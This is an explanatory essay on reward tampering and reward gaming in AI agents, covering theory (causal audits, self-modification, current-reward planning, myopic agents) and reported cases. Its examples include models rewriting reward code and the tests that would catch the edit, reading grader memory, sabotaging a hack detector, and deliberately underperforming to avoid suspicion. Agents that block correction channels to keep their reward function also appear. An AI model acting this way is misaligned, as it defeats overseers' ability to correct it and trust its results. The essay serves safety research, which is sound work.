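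| Agent's observation | A surveillance agent short-circuits its cameras, so it sees no crime | A vacuum cleaner points its sensors at the clean part of the room | Observation |
| Training data | A program that runs a city submits citizens' feedback to itself | A robot asks a leading question and gets the answer it expected | Feedback |
| Person's observation | The agent plants news stories about how much good it has done | A robot holds its hand where it seems to be grasping an object | Feedback |
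| Person | The agent supplies a drug that makes people approve of anything | Someone under threat gives high ratings for bad behavior | Feedback |

Only the robot hand is a real case, from experiments in learning from human preferences. The others are scenarios that Everitt and Hutter considered plausible for more capable systems. In the most detailed one, a city's residents give feedback on a website to steer the program that runs their water, electricity and traffic. While trying to improve the website, the program learns that it can submit unlimited feedback itself. It approves all its own actions, including this approval, until the residents' feedback hardly counts.

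Changing the reward signal affects the reward only at that step, but changing the reward model can affect every later reward. Everitt and Hutter found, however, that in their examples with a fixed reward function, almost any one shortcut was enough to remove the agent's reason to do what its designer wanted. Blocking five of the six shortcuts may therefore achieve little if the agent can find the sixth.

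The audit cannot reveal a route that the designer left out of the graph. Everitt and Hutter also caution that the audit assumes the agent and designer agree on what counts as a time step, an action and an observation.

### From six nodes to four targets, and then to three

Leike and colleagues reduce these nodes to four targets: the feedback for the reward model, the observation it uses, the code that implements it, and the machine register that holds the reward. "Feedback" covers the training data, the person giving it, and what that person sees. Everitt and Hutter had already grouped these together, reasoning that corrupting a person, or what a person sees, causes trouble only by corrupting the data. This holds for the reward model, but drugging a person harms them much more than altering their answers on the way to the computer.

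This part of the agenda has a firmer link to earlier theory than off-policy feedback does. Leike and colleagues cite the 2018 report, divide the reward process into nearly the same parts, and use the division to argue that tampering needs its own remedies. But they inherited a checklist, which would work just as well for an agent unrelated to AIXI.

In their 2019 paper on reward tampering, which replaced the 2018 report, Everitt and colleagues made three main changes. First, they narrowed the subject. The audit had covered both badly specified functions and functions that the agent modified, but the 2019 paper covers only tampering. It also sorts tampering into three problems, according to whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or its input. The agenda's code and register both belong to the first problem, since the paper's example of an agent overwriting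 a reward variable appears there.

The third change replaced the causal graph with a causal influence diagram, which has special nodes for the agent's decisions and for the quantities it tries to maximize. This gives a mechanical test for whether an agent has a reason to tamper with something. A path of arrows must lead from one of the agent's actions to that thing, and another must lead from there to the agent's reward without passing through any of the agent's later actions. If every path to the reward passes through a later action, the agent can benefit only by getting better information.

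Suppose a robot reads a thermometer before deciding whether to open a window. If its reward depends on the actual room temperature, the reading affects the reward only through the robot's decision, so the robot has a reason to repair a broken thermometer but none to falsify its reading. If the reward depends on the reading itself, the reading also affects the reward directly, and the robot may be able to increase its reward by holding a match under the thermometer.

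The diagram shows what would help an agent that pursues the stated objective. Everitt and colleagues note that a real agent's behavior also depends on its training algorithm, its data and the random numbers used in training.

### Agents that steer what they are taught

The agenda's source for tampering with feedback is Armstrong's 2015 paper on motivated value selection, which predates the audit. Armstrong considered agents that start with uncertain values and learn the right ones by asking people. Such an agent already has values while it is learning, so it may care which answer it gets. It could ask someone likely to give the answer it prefers, or wait until that person is tired. It could also ask leading questions or, in extreme cases, bribe or threaten people or send itself the answers.

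Armstrong's main example is an agent that assigns a 50% probability to each of two views, that baking cakes is good or that killing people is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 point if the view that favors it is correct. It can ask its programmers before acting, and it already knows they would say "cake". If it asks, it will care only about cakes and bake one, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids asking. If it could bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up something to get the answer.

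The agent goes wrong because it can predict the answer without already believing it. Armstrong's first fix requires that no action change, on average, the agent's probability that a given utility function is correct. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must then favor cake before it asks. The same rule applies to ordinary beliefs. For example, looking in a fridge should not change, on average, a person's probability that it contains milk.

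But this isn't enough if a statement mixes facts with values. Suppose the agent can make three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is the easy one before it acts. Making three of the easy thing is worth 1.5 by its undecided values. Now suppose a reliable source is ready to tell it that the hard thing is the good one. Once it knew this, it would make one of the hard thing, for a value of 1, so it avoids the source. Its probability for cakes would average 50% whether it listened or not, so the first repair has no effect. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to hold given any fact *h*:

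$$E\big[P(C(u) \mid h, a)\big] = P(C(u) \mid h) \quad \text{for every utility function } u \text{ and action } a$$

Here *C*(*u*) means that *u* is the correct utility function. Armstrong did not know how to build an agent that meets this condition, and suspected it might be too strict to be useful.

The alternative in the same paper is to compensate the agent for changes in its values. When it switches from one utility function to another, its score goes down by what it expects to achieve under the new one and up by what it would have expected under the old one. If continuing to bake is worth 1 and switching to deaths is worth 3, the switch subtracts 3 and adds 1, so the agent expects a total of 1 either way and has no reason to seek or resist the change. But it also has no reason to keep the channel for corrections working, and it would give up anything it might value later for a tiny gain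 now.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish two reasons an agent might corrupt its training data. An agent has a direct incentive if it wants the false data to mislead the reward model into giving it high rewards, as the city program does. It has an indirect incentive if it prefers the same behavior for any other reason. For example, a robot might unplug the router that carries its owner's complaints because it needs the socket to charge. The test is whether the agent would still prefer its plan if the plan led to the same actions and observations but different data. The robot would, since it only wants the socket, so its incentive is indirect.

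An indirect incentive is dangerous mainly when the bad data reinforces the behavior that produced it. Otherwise the agent eventually does something else, accurate data arrives again and the user can correct the reward model. Decoupled feedback helps by letting the reward model check data from one situation against data from others. It may not stop an agent with a direct incentive, which can accept low rewards at first and keep sending false data until the reward model fits it. Making the reward model learn more slowly would make it harder to corrupt this way, but the user would also need longer to correct it after the agent had fooled its own camera. Everitt and Hutter's main remedies for the direct incentive change how the agent uses the reward model when it plans.

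This is a problem for the simplest form of reward modeling. Many neural-network agents are model-free, meaning they learn how much reward to expect from each action without building an explicit model of the world. According to Everitt and Hutter, such an agent in effect maximizes the scores that the reward model will give after further training. If the agent can influence that training, it has a direct incentive to do so. Better security doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent can still influence the reward model through the proper channel by asking a leading question.

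### Gaming, tampering and the border between them

The agenda splits reward hacking into gaming and tampering because the two seem to need different remedies. This split leaves out reward corruption that no agent exploits, such as errors from a broken sensor, which can still cause an agent to learn the wrong behavior.

In principle, a better reward model is enough to stop gaming, but Leike and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether this will work in practice and call it possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. A more accurate model doesn't help against some kinds of tampering. Suppose the reward model has correctly learned to give −100 to an agent that writes to its own reward register. If the agent writes 1,000 to the register, that number replaces the penalty and the agent receives 1,000. The agenda recommends protecting the reward model's software and hardware to prevent cases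 like this. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues doubted that isolation or encryption would hold against increasingly capable agents, and looked for ways to remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

The argument is weaker for two of the agenda's four targets, observations and feedback. When an agent covers its camera or misleads its user, the reward model still calculates the reward. If the model has learned from other situations that covering cameras is bad, and can detect that the agent is about to do it, a low score can deter the agent. The model's accuracy therefore matters for both kinds of tampering, as Everitt and Hutter recognized when they recommended decoupled feedback against them.

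Some cases also count as both tampering and gaming. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a factory robot sticks colored tape on things until its reward function mistakes the unfinished job for a finished one. They list this as corruption of the observation, which the agenda counts as tampering. But under gaming, the agenda discusses inputs designed to fool the reward model, which an agent would have to create by arranging things in its environment, as the robot does with the tape.

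A harder case is an agent that edits its own tests. Suppose a programming agent gets a reward of 1 if its program passes all the tests in a folder. If it writes a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns memorized answers, it is gaming the reward, and new tests with different inputs would expose it. If it replaces the tests with ones that always pass, adding new tests doesn't help, because it can replace those too. Storing the tests where the agent can't change them would solve this problem, which suggests that replacing the tests is tampering.

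Whether changing the tests is tampering depends on what counts as the reward function. The 2019 paper defines tampering as changing the objective, and gaming as exploiting mistakes in an objective that stays the same. If the objective is to pass the original tests, the agent has tampered with it. If it is to pass whatever tests are in the folder, the agent has gamed it by finding an input that scores too well. The code is the same in both cases, so only the designer's intention can distinguish them.

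Locking the test folder, the usual remedy for tampering, also fails if the user wants the agent to update outdated tests, because the agent then can't do the task. A person or reward model has to read each edit and judge whether it is legitimate, which is the remedy for gaming. If the training system secretly uses its own copy of the tests, the agent's edits don't affect the reward, though they still show something about what the agent is prepared to do. For an engineer, asking which defense would have stopped the agent is more useful than deciding what to call its behavior.

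### What language models have done since

Leike and colleagues' main example of tampering in 2018 was a bug in the video game Super Mario World. The bug lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program itself a higher score. They called such examples "somewhat contrived" and thought that careful software design might be enough to prevent them. That was reasonable when most agents played games, but a language model that writes and runs programs routinely works with files, which may include the script that grades its work.

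In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly dishonest behavior, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a task it had not been trained on, in which it could see and edit a copy of the code that computed its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, the model rewrote the code to increase its reward, and in seven of these it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials. The rate was tiny and the training unusual, but the experiment showed that a model rewarded for flattery and other dishonest behavior could tamper with its reward without being trained to do so.

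A year later, researchers were seeing such behavior in models that had not been specially trained to produce it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, where it could see the complete scoring code, and in under 1% on another. In one run, the model searched the computer's memory for the correct answer the scoring program had calculated, returned that answer, and interfered with the measurement of how long the work had taken. Good software design would have prevented some of this, so the agenda's advice was sound.

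In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to behave badly on unrelated tests. When they asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it sabotaged the tool in 12% of attempts. Telling a model during training that such cheating is acceptable can partly prevent this wider misbehavior.

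*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes more recent cases. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. The model was managing what a person auditing its work would observe. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to METR to learn about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

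In up to a third of runs on tests designed to reveal an interest in grading, versions of o3 looked for the grader or read its code. Reading the code is neither gaming nor tampering, because it doesn't exploit a mistake in the reward process or change it, but the agent can learn from the code how to do either. In the 2019 diagrams, this would count as seeking information, so an engineer who looked only for tampering incentives would miss it.

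### How Apollo Research and OpenAI measured reward-seeking

Cheating alone doesn't reveal a model's goal. In a summary of the same study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering how its reward is computed. A model might also think constantly about its grader and behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behavior. The study, by OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a test or a monitor.

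To measure this, the researchers change the model's beliefs about the grader and look for changes in its behavior. They write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and training manuals, that describe an imaginary world in which the grader prefers one thing. Then they train the model on these documents as ordinary text. They don't put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognize that as a test.

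An early version of the method failed. When the documents said that the grader preferred a certain programming style, models tended to infer that users preferred it too, so a change in style could also have been an attempt to please users. The final version therefore sets the grader against somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style *f* and users prefer the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

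$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows users. A habit of using style *f* raises both rates, so its effect mostly cancels out of the gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved throughout a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They first used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 programming evaluations, o3 increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers as training progressed. Its choices shifted much less when the conflict was between two other parties.

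They also tested honesty with an evaluation in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can't finish its task without it. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
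|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not teach it to do so. Believing that the grader rewards honesty cut the rate to 9%. This is not reassuring, since it suggests that the model's honesty could disappear again if it believed that the grader rewarded something else. Højmark and colleagues suspect that all the documents made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking, which would explain why both early copies broke fewer promises than before.

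The researchers also tested the method on models whose aims they knew or could guess. They trained three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organization, had trained to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. A second model trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had not learned to cheat as thoroughly.

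The measurements show that a model can become more focused on its grader during ordinary capability training. They cover mainly programming tasks and unfinished versions of o3, so they don't show how often a released model favors its grader in conversation.

### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, and the audit and the later diagrams describe what would benefit an agent that maximizes reward or some function of it. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning may not be such an agent. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward only strengthens whatever computations led up to it. Rewarding a network for washing dishes makes it more inclined to wash dishes, but if it has never tampered with its reward register, training has never strengthened any inclination to do so.

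There is good evidence that trained agents can fail to learn to pursue reward at all. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known experiment in which an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a video game level. The agent kept running to the right even when the coin was somewhere else, so it had learned to pursue neither reward nor coins.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes small agents that were rewarded for satisfying simulated needs and could reset those needs with an easy action. The agents learned to press the reset and stopped solving their task, even though solving it would have been the best policy under the same reward. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible, and understood how to get it, would have solved the task. These agents got less reward than they could have, and were pursuing neither reward nor anything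 else their designers had in mind. In the follow-up, a computer search through many possible reward functions for ones that led to good performance gave no protection against a reset that was absent during the search. A shortcut can therefore be a serious problem whatever trained agents want.

Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued the other side in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a device that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two explanations, that its reward depends on the number on the device or that it depends on whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

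A small calculation shows why a planning agent might try this. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.5 per step and has 100 steps left. It gives up one step's reward, 0.5, to run the experiment. If the reward depends on what the camera sees, each of the remaining 99 steps will be worth 1 instead of 0.5, a gain of 49.5. Trying the paper is therefore worthwhile if the agent thinks that explanation has a probability of just over 1%. Ring and Orseau's delusion box raised a similar question, but here the agent also has a reason to find out whether the shortcut exists.

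This answers part of Turner's objection, because the agent can reason its way to tampering from experience in which it never tampered, and so was never rewarded for it. But the argument assumes that the agent can think of both explanations, has no strong built-in preference for the innocent one, can test them with little effort, and has actions that can reach the camera. Above all, it assumes that the agent plans to get more of whatever it has learned to identify as its reward. Turner argues that training may never produce an agent that plans for that.

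The o3 results bear on this disputed assumption. The late version changed its behavior after reading about an imaginary grader, with no rewards in between to strengthen the new behavior. A fixed set of habits that ignored the grader could not easily produce a 78-point gap. So training on reward can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about what earns reward, at least on some tasks. The early version's much smaller gap suggests that training doesn't have to produce such a model. Højmark and colleagues agree with Turner that a model can take highly rewarded actions without any concept of reward.

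There is less evidence for the rest of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument. The documents changed the model's predictions of what the grader would reward, but the promise test gave it no way to take control of the grader. A model that tailors its answers to a grader won't necessarily tamper with the grader. In the closest experiment, by Denison and colleagues, the model did rewrite its reward code, but rarely and after unusual preparation.

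It is also unclear why a model would want to please its grader. It might value approval for its own sake or seek it to keep its developers from modifying it, and Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between the two. The motive matters for tampering because a model that values a high reward for its own sake would have a reason to seize the register that holds it even after training had ended, while a model that pleases its grader only to avoid modification would lose interest in the register once the reward no longer affected its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several about equally plausible aims, and that focusing on it would oversimplify the risks.

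## Planning with the current reward function as a defense against tampering

An agent that plans to maximize the number its reward register will hold has a reason to overwrite the register. Leike and colleagues suggest that model-based agents, which predict where a plan would lead, should instead evaluate the predicted outcomes with the current reward model. They claim "principled solutions" to reward tampering on the grounds that such an agent has no incentive to change its reward function or manipulate the register, and they cite Jürgen Schmidhuber, Stephen Omohundro and Everitt's thesis in support.

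The claim holds for the register but is less certain for the reward function, because under the agenda the user is also meant to keep correcting the reward model while the agent works.

### How the argument developed

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that switching to the new code now has a higher expected utility than keeping the old code and continuing to search. It evaluates both options with its present utility function. Suppose a chess program of this kind could replace its goal of winning with a goal that every position satisfies. It would reject the replacement because it would then play worse chess, which has lower utility under its present goal.

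Planning this way protects the program's goal but not necessarily its rewards. The typical utility function in Schmidhuber's paper is the expected sum of future reward inputs. A program with that goal would keep it, but could still gain by faking the inputs. One of the paper's example axioms rules out a simple version of this by assuming that only external inputs can change the bits that hold the reward. That protection comes from the hardware rather than from how the program plans.

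Omohundro (2008) generalized the argument in *The basic AI drives*. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it, so almost any advanced agent will protect its utility function from modification. Omohundro expected such agents to also protect the systems that measure their utility. This second prediction fits AIXI poorly, because AIXI's goal is to maximize its reward signal, and corrupting the measurement can raise that signal.

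Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016) formalized the argument and proved theorems about it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, one part of each action affects the world and the other selects the utility function, or the policy, that the agent will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates what a real agent could do but makes a guarantee of safety stronger.

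Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility function to 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it judges the future:

| Agent | Utility function it judges the future by | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Either its present or its future policy | Types the command |
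| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | May or may not type the command |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will have at the time | Does not type the command |

For the hedonistic agent, no option is better than the command, which gives it a utility of 1 at every step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total is 10, the highest possible. The ignorant agent assumes that it will carry on as planned, so it assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in how they modify it. It might therefore damage its own circuits without counting this as a loss.

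The realistic agent expects that it would stop trying to win after typing the command. The proof generalizes this. If the agent switched to a policy that acts worse, by its present utility function, after some observation, its expected utility would fall, because every observation has a positive probability in the model. An optimal agent would therefore not make the switch. Hibbard's *Model-Based Utility Functions* had reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem drops that condition, so an agent that breaks ties arbitrarily is also safe.

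Everitt, Filan and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is nearly tautological, because by definition it maximizes the quantity they use to measure performance. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it. It covers only changes to the agent itself, so the agent could still alter the chess program to report a win.

### Predicted signals and current scores

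Everitt's thesis and the 2018 technical report by Everitt and Hutter apply this reasoning to reward functions. They compare two objectives for an agent that is making a plan at time *t*:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, r_k}_{\text{future reward signals}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\sum_{k} \gamma^k\, R_t(h_k)}_{\text{current scores of simulated futures}}$$

Here γ discounts later steps, *r<sub>k</sub>* is the reward signal the agent will receive at step *k*, and *h<sub>k</sub>* is the history up to that step if the agent follows the plan. *R<sub>t</sub>* is the reward function at the time of planning. An agent that plans with signals predicts the evaluations it will receive, whereas one that plans with current scores predicts events and evaluates them itself. Because *R<sub>t</sub>* is already fixed when the agent plans, nothing the plan would do to the reward function or the register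 can affect it.

The table compares three plans for a cleaning robot over ten steps, without discounting. Its reward function scores camera images.

| Plan | Signal per step | Total signal | Current score per step | Total current score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Overwrite the register | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fool the camera | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

A robot that maximizes its reward signal is indifferent between overwriting the register and fooling the camera, and prefers either to cleaning. If the robot instead scores plans with its current reward function, overwriting the register is the worst plan. The robot predicts images of a dirty room, which the current function scores 0, and ignores the number in the register. But fooling the camera is still the best plan, because the predicted images show a clean room.

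Everitt and Hutter prove the general result that, when an agent plans to maximize its current reward function, a future with the maximum reward signal at every step is optimal only if that function also gives it the maximum score.

Planning with the current reward function removes the incentive to tamper but doesn't forbid tampering. If overwriting the register takes no time, a robot that does it while also cleaning the room still scores 6 under the current function, so it has no reason to refrain. If overwriting takes one step, the score falls to 5.4 and the robot leaves the register alone. The designer can also add a penalty for overwriting, which the robot can't escape by changing the register because it has already counted the penalty while planning.

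Being realistic in the 2016 sense is not a substitute for scoring future outcomes with the current reward function. A realistic agent preserves its utility function, but if that function is the sum of future reward signals, it does not depend on which reward function produces them. The agent would therefore replace a strict reward function with a generous one. The two properties are independent, and Everitt and Hutter believed they were the first to separate them clearly.

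The robot would reject the camera plan only if the reward function scored it below 0.6 per step, which requires information beyond the latest image. In the 2021 version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use the agenda's existence proof to argue that a suitable reward function exists. They add the condition, missing from the proof, that some fixed policy reliably does the task. The reward function can then give reward only while the agent follows that policy. In their grid example, this means rewarding one step up, then one step to the right, then standing still. They concede that anyone able to write such a function could more easily program the policy directly.

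They consider it more promising to reward the agent for what it believes about the world, as Hibbard proposed. This creates a new problem if the agent's world model is still training. The internal code (0.9, 0.1) might now represent 90% confidence that the room is clean, but after the next update represent 90% confidence that it is dirty. A reward function that takes these codes as input would then reward the opposite behavior. The agent therefore has to evaluate its plans with its current world model as well as its current reward function.

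### When the agent expects a correction

Leike and colleagues recommend online feedback, or training the reward model in parallel with the agent, because agents learn to exploit a reward model that no longer receives corrections. The reward model an agent uses for planning may therefore change later, and the agent's plans depend on whether it takes this into account.

Suppose a robot's reward model gives 0.8 per step for collecting rocks and 0 for collecting diamonds. The user wants diamonds and will correct the model after three steps. The robot could use its first step to disable the channel that carries the correction.

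| Robot | Score if it allows the correction | Score if it blocks the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Foresees the change | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 |
| Does not foresee the change | 10 × 0.8 = 8.0 | 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 |

Both robots judge the ten steps by the current reward model. One robot predicts that after the correction it will collect diamonds, to which the current model assigns no value, so it blocks the correction. The other plans as if it would keep collecting rocks for all ten steps, so by its calculation blocking the correction would waste a step.

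The foreseeing robot corresponds to the realistic agent of 2016, and the other to the ignorant agent. The second robot can still have a world model that represents corrections to itself, as long as its planner assumes that it will carry out the plan it chooses. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some standard learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Q-learning, which assumes the best possible action at every later step, may ignore changes to the agent, while some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may account for them.

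Everitt and Hutter warned that an agent that foresees changes and plans with its present reward model would want to stop new data from training that model. It could do so by corrupting the reward model so that it no longer learns, or by incapacitating the person or organization that supplies the data. They concluded that designers should never combine the two features. Their report is dated June 2018, and Everitt also co-wrote the agenda, which appeared in November without this warning.

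### Stationary, dynamic and counterfactual reward

The conflict arises from one particular way of using a reward model that is still learning. Everitt and Hutter compare it with two others. Write *RM*(*h* | *d*) for the score that the reward model gives to a history *h* after training on data *d*. An agent at time *t* can score a simulated history in these ways:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stationary:}\quad & RM(h \mid d_{\text{past}})\\
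\text{dynamic:}\quad & RM(h \mid d_{\text{past}},\, d_{\text{future}})\\
\text{counterfactual:}\quad & E\big[RM(h \mid \tilde d\,)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

**Stationary reward**, the approach the agenda describes, uses only the data the user has already supplied. The agent gains nothing by planning to falsify future feedback, since future feedback does not affect the score. Everitt and Hutter prove this only for agents that do not foresee changes to themselves. Such agents do nothing to protect the reward model from hackers or accidents, and they have no reason to ask the user questions. If such an agent builds helper agents, a correction to the main agent may never reach the helpers. The agent can also fail to use what it knows. If it has learned that people disapprove of stealing, but the user has not yet given feedback about stealing, it will steal until somebody notices and supplies that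 feedback.

An agent that plans with its current reward function can also make inconsistent plans, because each update to that function gives it a somewhat different goal. Everitt and Hutter compare the worst case to a person who keeps making dental appointments and cancelling each one on the day.

**Dynamic reward** scores a plan with the reward model that would result from training on the feedback the plan produces. The agent in the last example would refrain from stealing because it predicts the user's reaction. It also has no general reason to keep the reward model from learning. But it can choose a plan because of the feedback the plan would produce. In one of the report's examples, the reward model is a simple table that stores a score for each history, and the true reward for any history is at most 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent can get a total of at most 5 by behaving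 honestly, but it gets 10 if it enters a score of 1 for everything it does.

A Bayesian design can remove this incentive. The agent and the reward model share one set of beliefs about what the user wants, and evidence the agent has planned to fabricate does not change those beliefs. Another option is to keep the reward model separate and permit only plans under which its expected future beliefs equal its present ones. This is close to the restriction in value reinforcement learning, and again there may be no plan that satisfies it. Full Bayesian reasoning usually requires too much computation. The designer must also specify how feedback depends on the user's goals, including feedback the agent has tampered with, and the agent cannot learn this from data because it never observes the true reward.

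**Counterfactual reward** trains the reward model, in simulation, on the feedback *d̃* that the user would have given if the agent had followed some harmless default policy. For example, a robot's reward model might be trained on what its owner would have said if the robot had simply stood in the kitchen and listened. The robot's current actions can't change what the owner would have said, so it has no reason to falsify or block feedback, even if it foresees changes to itself. The method requires a second simulation of the past and future, and a reward model trained on the results, in principle at every step. The default policy might also never reach the situations that matter, as when a robot that only listens in the kitchen never hears an opinion about the bathroom. The robot may also ignore a correction that would not have come up under the default policy.

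Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each kind would do in a small grid world. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function gives more reward for rocks. The agent can visit the user, who corrects the reward function, or step on tiles that change the function directly.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes signals | Changes the reward function to favor both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
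| Stationary, foresees changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Stationary, does not foresee changes | Does not avoid the user, gets corrected, and collects diamonds |
| Dynamic, Bayesian | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual | Predicts the correction it would have received, and collects diamonds |

The stationary agent that does not foresee changes succeeds partly because of the layout, since it has no reason to avoid the user or look for them. The last two agents have an incentive to gather more information, which is usually welcome, although Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might interrogate a user forcefully to get it. They also propose an agent that uses a Bayesian or counterfactual method but does not foresee changes to that method, so the user can switch the method off without resistance if it causes trouble.

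All these results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, the agent may have a reason to change it, for instance to convince a trading partner that it will cooperate.

### How much of the agenda's claim survives

The agenda's claim holds for only some of the tampering targets it lists. Planning with the current reward model removes the reason to overwrite the register or to rewrite the reward model's code for a higher score, but not the reason to falsify observations. Its effect on feedback tampering depends on whether the agent foresees its own correction, a condition Leike and colleagues do not mention.

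Their wording is literally correct even for an agent that foresees the user's corrections, since such an agent has no incentive to change its reward function. But it does have an incentive to keep the function the same by blocking those corrections. Blocking them interferes with the feedback for the reward model, which the agenda counts as reward tampering.

Leike and colleagues list it as an advantage of model-based agents that they adapt quickly when the reward model changes. Read charitably, this suggests an agent that makes a plan, receives an update and plans again, without having considered the update beforehand. A planner works this way by construction if it searches through sequences of actions and assumes it will carry out the best one. Such a planner can score plans with the current reward model and still receive online feedback. The user then has to accept the faults of a stationary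 agent that does not foresee changes. The most important is that it will neither ask for feedback nor protect the channel that carries it. Leike and colleagues hope that agents will share responsibility for deciding when they need feedback, so something outside the planner would have to request it.

Of the agenda's borrowings discussed so far, this one most clearly meets the three tests of inheritance. Leike and colleagues cite the earlier work, use its ideas in the same sense, and make a claim that would be unsupported if the earlier results were false. However, they omit one of the conditions on those results. The method can fairly be called "principled", but "solutions to the reward tampering problem" overstates what it achieves.

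### Shorter horizons

Another remedy leaves the reward signal as the objective and limits how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that overwriting the register takes three steps of preparation with no reward, then yields a reward of 1 per step. Honest work yields 0.6 per step. Over ten steps, overwriting yields 7 and working yields 6. Over seven steps, overwriting yields 4 and working yields 4.2, so an agent that looks no further than seven steps ahead keeps working. A shorter horizon gives no protection against a shortcut that yields reward immediately, and it also prevents the agent from making useful long-term plans.

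Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter built their 2020 proposal for an "unambitious" artificial general intelligence on this idea. Their boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator reads its output and types in rewards. The interaction is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximize only the rewards in the current one. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends. The agent might persuade the operator to go out and do something on its behalf, but the results would come too late to affect its current rewards, so it has no incentive to seek power outside the room.

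The agent still has to learn that its rewards work this way. Its experience might also fit a model of the world in which events outside the room affect its reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter therefore give less weight to models that need more memory, and assume that including irrelevant outside events takes more memory than leaving them out. Under this and other assumptions, the agent eventually has no reason to influence the outside world and earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. It could still deceive the operator inside the room, where a false but convincing answer can earn full reward. Like AIXI, the agent is an idealization and would take far too much computation to run.

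In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied short horizons to neural networks in *MONA*, which stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. MONA reinforces each action only for its immediate reward, but that reward includes an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be in the long run. If an action helps set up a trick that the overseer does not understand, the trick's eventual success never reinforces the action.

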